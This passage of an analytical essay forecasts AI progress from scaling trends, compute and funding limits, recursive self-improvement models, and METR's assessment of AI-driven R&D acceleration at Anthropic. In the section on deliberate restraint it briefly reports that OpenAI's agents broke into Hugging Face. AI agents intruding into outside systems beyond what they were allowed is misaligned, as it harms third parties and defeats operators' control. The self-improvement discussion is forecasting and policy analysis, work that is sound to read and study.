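|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 0.03 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss that scaling can remove. At 5-fold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take five years.

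The value of E is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which would leave Chinchilla with only about 0.16 of removable loss.

A model whose loss is close to E may still be far from the limit of its abilities. The loss is an average over all text, and most tokens are easy or depend on chance. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 10% to 90%. The model now usually succeeds where it used to fail, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0002.

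Tasks with many steps also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts. At 99%, it completes the task in 82%. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to extrapolating perplexity applies here too. The law can predict a model's loss before anyone trains it, but not what the model will be able to do.

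### Power, chips, data and time

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, Epoch AI, August 2024) estimates the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
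| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and it would continue the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch had measured. The tightest limits were power and chips.

Construction has roughly kept up with this forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed for nine months, they would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, or 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of 21 million chips, 14 times as many.

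The record number of chips at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a site with 21 million chips would open in early 2029, and a nine-month training run there would finish late that year. But Meta's Hyperion site is due to have only 3.7 million chips by January 2028. If that is the next record, the doubling time is about 11 months, and the training run would finish in early 2031. Companies could finish sooner by combining several sites.

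Finding enough power for these sites is both a local and a national problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies have already started most of the large sites that will open before late 2028. Public opposition may affect later sites. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

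Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Supply is also fragile because almost all of this computing power depends on a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

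The leading AI companies' compute has so far grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will grow by a third each year, double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world total, and its growth would slow sooner if rivals were competing for the same chips.

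The supply of text is probably closer to its limit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the stock of useful public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with an interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that companies would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The model in the 10,000-fold row of the scaling table needs 140 trillion tokens, and the one in the last row needs far more than the central estimate. Companies can train on the same text several times, add images and video, or have models generate new data. These options ease the shortage, but it is less clear how far a system can surpass people by learning from what people have written.

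Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, companies will reach nine months around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

The length of a training run is limited because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a run lasts T years and must finish on a fixed date, while chips and methods improve at a combined exponential rate of g per year. The run's effective compute is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods 3-fold, g is 1.5 and the best length is eight months. If methods improve 10-fold, it is between four and five months. Companies can update some of their methods during a run, so the true limit is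 longer than calculated here.

When training runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless companies add chips faster. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, 5-fold growth would fall to 3.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018, which would imply a larger drop, to 2.9-fold.

### The cost of staying on the trend

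Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. If that spending grew by 77% a year for four more years, it would reach $7.1 trillion in 2030, 9.8 times the 2026 figure. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and almost 1% of world output, so the four companies would be spending about 21% of current US GDP, or between 6 and 7% of current world output. If US GDP grew by 5% a year, including inflation, their spending would still be above 17% of US GDP in 2030.

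Companies could not pay for this from their current businesses. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown by 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash in about the third quarter of 2026. If spending and cash were both $725 billion in 2026 and cash kept growing by 23% a year, cash would reach $1.7 trillion in 2030, and the companies would need another $5.4 trillion from other sources that year.

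Some companies have already turned to outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

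Whether investors keep paying depends on what AI earns. A Stanford panel, AI100, concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the benefits do not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns. But Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue growing like that could pay for much more hardware, though it would require many more customers or much more valuable work.

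Spending is very unlikely to follow the trend to 2030. Epoch AI says that once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips, 4-fold growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How much slower progress would be

Slower growth in compute would not slow progress by the same proportion, because efficiency also contributes. Forecasters often multiply the two to get "effective compute". Suppose the ECI, which now rises by 14 points a year, gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The table shows how fast the ECI would rise if growth in compute slowed, under three assumptions about efficiency.

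| Yearly growth in training compute | Efficiency grows 10-fold | Efficiency grows 3-fold | All efficiency gains come from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the current trend | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| 2.5-fold, matching new chip sales | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.8-fold, spending grows with cash flow | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.5-fold, spending stays flat | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The assumption about efficiency matters as much as the one about spending. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year regardless of compute, flat spending would slow the current pace by less than a third. If all the gains come from scale, it would slow the pace by three quarters. The actual slowdown would probably be somewhere in between, because better data can help a model of any size.

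The dates depend heavily on the rate of progress. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. By Naam's conversion, extending that to a working month would require a gain of 27 ECI points. That would take just under two years at 14 points a year, over three years at 8, and nearly eight years at 3.5.

Compute grows in all of these cases, so none produces a plateau. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. If spending stopped growing, companies would still add chips to the ones they had, newer chips would be better, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute available. On this evidence, limits on funding are more likely to slow the trend than to end it, unless investors lose confidence and spending falls sharply.

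### Whether new methods can take over

Since 2024, companies have relied more on letting models reason for longer and on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that both methods need a lot of compute to improve a model. From OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models, he estimates that a gain that takes 100 times as much compute when the model runs would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

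Part of the reason is that a model learns little from each attempt. In ordinary training on text, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

Reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because companies used so little of it. If it takes up 0.01% of a training budget, a company can easily afford to scale it up 1,000-fold, to 10% of the original budget. Scaling it up another 1,000-fold would cost 100 times the original budget. Ord thinks companies had already made most of the cheap increase by October 2025, when the largest known run was Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training.

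With longer reasoning, the drawback is that users pay for the extra compute every time they run a task. A task that costs $1 to run would cost $100 with a hundred times the compute, and the price would stay high until chips or software improved. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the world's capacity for running agents would take about three years to grow a hundredfold, and every task could use the full increase only if people ran no more tasks than before.

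In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The ECI showed no slowdown in the year after his essay, but that is compatible with his argument, because companies were also paying much more to run their models. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Comparing models at a fixed cost per task would test his view better.

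Similarly, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the AI100 panel's main findings that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This is a change in where progress comes from, though her headline that scaling is "running out of road" suggests stagnation. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

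The best reply to Ord and the panel is that new techniques have taken over when older ones became too expensive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. It also says that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the transformer did. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A forecast extrapolated only from the older kind of model would have missed more than half of that progress.

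This record contains only a few cases, and nobody can schedule the next breakthrough, so Ge and colleagues' warning about growth that depends on new methods applies here too. Some evidence also suggests that researchers are exploring a narrower range of ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint in which Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly computer scientists spread their attention across topics. On a scale where 0 is perfectly even, the figure rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. However, Lu and colleagues counted nouns in abstracts as ideas and left out most unpublished work in industry, so we can infer little from their results about what companies might find.

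Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning alone can sustain the present rate of progress for many more years. It doesn't rule out another method, or enough small improvements in data and software to make up the difference. A forecast that the current rate will last beyond about 2028 depends on one of these, because money for continued scaling is likely to run short around then.

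### Deliberate restraint

Companies can also choose to slow the trend, and some briefly did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

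Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for more lasting restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary.

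How much a pause delays progress depends mainly on how many companies join it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At 14 points a year, a two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI alone stopped for six months and Anthropic kept improving at that rate, the best score would stay at 166 for about seven weeks, then rise again. A six-month pause by every leading company would delay progress by up to six months.

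Even a joint pause might delay progress by less than its full length, because chip factories would keep running. If the world's AI compute kept tripling every year, it would grow 1.7-fold in six months, and companies could then train larger models than before the pause. A longer-lasting slowdown would need an agreement that also limited compute, or one that companies still followed after the immediate danger had passed. Competition makes both kinds of agreement difficult. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

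## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Shortages of money, chips and text would slow AI progress, as would deliberate restraint, but AI systems' own work on AI research speeds it up. The trend in past models mostly reflects a period when people did nearly all of the research. If AI systems now do a growing share of it, better models speed up research, which produces better models, a feedback loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. The past rate of progress then becomes a poor guide to the future rate.

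### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

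Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

These steps alone don't guarantee an explosion. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Chalmers rules this out in his version of the argument by assuming that each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether that is true depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

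The feedback can also begin long before any machine is ultraintelligent. A system that only writes code for human researchers speeds up their work a little, so it can push AI progress above its past trend while AI is still well below human level.

### When growth speeds up, holds steady or fades

A standard model in the economics of growth, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, describes both effects:

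g = c × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of a technology, here the algorithmic efficiency of AI, and g is its growth rate. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

Suppose first that AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.6 and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

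| β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 15 months | 28 months | 78 months | 30 years |

Growth speeds up in the first row, holds steady in the second and fades in the third. In the first row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 64 months, so something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the growth. AI systems do all the research in every row, so complete automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

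At present people still direct the research, and companies keep adding staff and chips. Suppose this outside effort grows at a steady rate n, and AI assistance multiplies it by A^f. Growth settles at a constant rate when effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty:

λ(n + f × g) = β × g, so g = λn / (β − fλ)

Without feedback, f is zero and the rate is λn / β. Feedback therefore multiplies the long-run rate by 1 / (1 − r), where r = fλ / β is the share of the growing difficulty that AI's own help offsets. Progress is 1.25 times as fast as without feedback if r is 0.2, twice as fast if r is 0.5, and ten times as fast if r is 0.9. The formula gives a steady rate unless r is 1 or more, in which case growth keeps accelerating.

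Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a paper on this subject in July 2026, and they too asked whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. In the model, this means an r of at least 1. A company whose progress has doubled in speed may still be well below that.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022) that the feedback will fade because good ideas become harder to find. His best-known evidence concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the transistor count on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling stayed regular only because the industry kept adding researchers. Thorstad adds that ability often rises far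 more slowly than computing power. In computer chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly constant yearly gains in playing strength.

The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity from 1971 to 2014 was spread over 21 or 22 doublings of transistor density, one about every two years. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and twice the density allowed twice as many of them to run, each doubling would raise research effort by 100%, far more than the 14% needed. In the model, this is an r of about 5, which would mean very sharp acceleration.

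That figure is not a forecast either. Designing denser chips takes factories, equipment and slow physical experiments, which do not double when density does. AI research likewise depends on computing power for experiments. But the conversion shows that falling research productivity alone does not settle the question. Thorstad's argument also requires that AI's help grow more slowly than the difficulty of the research. Since transistors did none of the research behind Moore's law, its history provides no evidence on whether that is true.

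Thorstad's objection is also aimed at an explosion, which requires the acceleration to continue through many generations of machines. But AI may need only a few more years of progress to reach human level. Feedback with an r of 0.5 would double the pace over those years, even if ideas were getting harder to find, as he says they are.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff initially held a view close to Thorstad's. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. They changed their minds after the study reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, they examined Anthropic's data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was improving its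 models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in 2024, which it traced to reasoning models. METR's baseline already includes most of the period after that acceleration, so the new speed-up would come on top of it.

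Including unreleased models changes the result considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training finished between July and October. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely.

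The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but the real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem Lewis raised about units. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next. If tasks near the top of the scale are spaced too far apart, those 19 points may represent the same improvement as 11 points lower down, which would make the acceleration 1.1 instead of 1.9.

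*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look like a bigger change. If its earlier rate had been a third higher, the same recent rate would also give an acceleration of 1.4. For a forecast about the best AI from any company, 1.4 is the more relevant number, although METR saw no other company's unreleased models in this study.

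### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This is a subjective judgement based on mostly secret evidence, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. Taken literally, the estimate means that without AI, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times.

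Other causes mattered more in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and confidently credited the jump in ability at Mythos Preview to human research. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI assistance.

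The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these polls very little weight. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report in May, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such effects.

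Even if the twelve-fold figure is accurate, progress might only double in speed. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that research effort depends equally on people's work and on computing power for experiments. Making every researcher 12 times as productive would then speed progress up by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. These exponents are invented, but progress would generally speed up by less than researchers' productivity, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for it to run.

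Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. The result depends on how much of research is coding. In a simple model where coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research, but a weight of one quarter gives about 1.7 times. AI systems may also write longer code for the same job, which would lower both numbers.

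### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. The public version shows the general trend in the scores and METR's reasoning about them, but not the detailed figures on efficiency, training and staffing that METR used to choose between explanations. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the tests.

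METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This finding matters most for the future and is the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding means only that METR knew of no serious obstacle for that one year.

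Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

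Anthropic has an interest in the answer, though it isn't clear in which direction, because a high figure impresses investors before a stock-market listing but also invites regulation. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

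Outsiders have one independent source of evidence in public records of discoveries, which no company can redact. In August, Cunningham and his colleague Nate Rush looked at such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. If AI research has doubled in speed at the leading companies, the effects should eventually appear in these records.

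### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Six weeks before METR's report, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that the present pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace. In the growth model, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make long-run progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

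METR's figures allow a rough comparison. At Epoch AI's growth rates for the industry, training compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year and efficiency by about 1.0, for a total of 1.7. If each power of ten again adds a fixed number of points to the index, the total has to be 3.2 a year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. Compute is growing no faster than before, so efficiency has to grow by 2.5 powers of ten a year, 2.5 times its old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of this increase of 1.5, efficiency would be growing by only 1.3 powers of ten a year without it. AI has therefore made efficiency grow about 1.9 times as fast, and setting 1 / (1 − r) equal to 1.9 gives an r of about 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates.

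| Acceleration on the index | Progress in efficiency, old rate = 1 | Speed-up due to AI | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5-fold | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9-fold | 0.5 |
| 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.6-fold | 0.6 |

Every value is below 1, even at the top of METR's range, so these figures don't show a self-sustaining explosion. All but the lowest are above Naam's range, which suggests that he underestimated the feedback at Anthropic, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

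The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, which may not be true. If the tools brought a one-off gain in productivity, the pace will fall back and the true r is lower. If AI is still taking over new parts of the research, r will rise. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assists people and contributes little on its own so far, but METR expects autonomous work to play a larger role soon. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. That is another trend line with little history behind it, but the automation it projects is the development most likely to push r above 1.

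The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead attribute much of the speed-up to greater spending. METR's result on training compute doesn't refute them, because companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. In the model, faster growth in outside effort raises the rate of progress even without feedback. An acceleration caused by rising spending will end when companies can't increase their spending any further, which may be around 2028, whereas one caused by better tools can continue on a constant budget.

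The effects of higher spending and of AI speeding up AI research are hard to separate in practice. A company that pays for more AI agents is spending more on research, but it does so because the agents have become worth paying for. A year in which the research budget stayed flat would be a clear test. If progress continued at its new speed, most of the speedup would be due to the AI tools.

### Adjusting a trend line for feedback

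A forecaster can start from the existing trend and change its slope. The table shows how long gains of 27 and 140 ECI points would take under different assumptions. Mythos Preview is 27 points short of an 80% horizon of a working month.

| Assumption | Points per year | 27 points | 140 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows and efficiency slows with it | 8 | 3.4 years | 17.5 years |
| Present trend | 14 | 1.9 years | 10 years |
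| METR's estimate with all developers | 20 | 1.4 years | 7.1 years |
| METR's main estimate | 27 | 1.0 year | 5.3 years |
| Main estimate, with the pace doubling every year | 27 at first | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |

The present trend and the fastest case differ by just over a year for the nearer target and by almost eight years for the distant one. A forecaster can therefore allow for feedback with a modest shift when the target is close, but needs a much wider range when it is far away. The range should widen most toward earlier dates, because continued acceleration greatly shortens a long forecast. It should still include later dates, since a shortage of money or chips could cancel much of the gain.

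For the next year or two, the row for all developers is a reasonable central case for tasks that a computer can check. It covers more than one company and does not assume that acceleration will continue. The evidence is too weak to make the main estimate the central case for the whole industry, but strong enough to include. The evidence also surprised informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz says many people moved their forecasts earlier after reading the report.

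METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if the AECI's focus on checkable tasks exaggerates progress on other tasks, or underestimated it because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. For work that calls for judgement, a forecaster should stay closer to the old slope until there is direct evidence that it has changed. OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks come closest to such evidence so far.

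METR's factor of 1.9 is relative to the rate of progress before October 2025, so it should multiply that earlier rate. A line fitted only to the past year's models already includes any help AI gave in building them, so multiplying its slope by 1.9 would count that help twice.

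## Looking for a barrier at human level

The argument that rapid progress will take AI to human level or beyond assumes that no barrier will stop it at or just below that level. We can test this assumption without relying on the trend by looking at what limits brains and AI systems, and at what happened when machines passed people in particular tasks.

### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

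Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. His argument that the first will lead to the second has three premises:

1. If people create AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. If they create AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it.
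3. Extending the method will produce AI+.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to AI+, meaning AI above human level, within decades of its arrival, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. His argument doesn't depend on how fast AI has improved. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

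Premises 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on premise 1. Chalmers gives two exceptions to it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation means simulating a brain in software, and beyond a certain point, a more accurate simulation is closer to the original brain without being more intelligent. Chalmers expects that emulated brains would still help researchers find an extendible method, for example by running on faster hardware. He thinks ordinary programs, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible.

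Chalmers thinks it unlikely that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that any small change would reduce it. It would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. A mind can also vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible ways to improve it, and designers can jump to a distant design without building everything in between.

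These are good replies to a general limit on intelligence, but they apply less to the limits of a particular method. Today's language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote. This makes them similar to brain emulation, which Chalmers treats as an exception, because a better imitation of a person may only be more like that person. Whether premise 1 is true of language models depends on whether they can get beyond imitation.

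### What limits the brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas the circuits on a chip switch billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a machine the size of a building can still work as one system.

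Evolution also had fewer options than an engineer has. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. And evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky describes people as adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and notes that a brain with trillions of synapses struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

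Software is also easier than a brain to copy, edit and run on more hardware. These advantages make it unlikely that the limits on brains will also stop machines, but they don't show that a machine will think better than a person. Computers in the 1960s were already much faster than neurons, and they still played chess badly.

The room for improvement also varies by task, as tic-tac-toe and Go show. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, expects plenty of room in tasks that people do very inefficiently, such as mental arithmetic, and in tasks that go faster when someone thinks faster. Overall, she guesses there is a lot of room above human level, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

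### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky argues that machines will cross the human range quickly. He places the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees and mice some way below them and a great deal of empty space above, whereas people tend to imagine the two at opposite ends. He puts them so close together because their brains have the same parts and differ only in minor ways. On this view, an AI system that reached the village idiot's level would pass Einstein's very soon afterwards.

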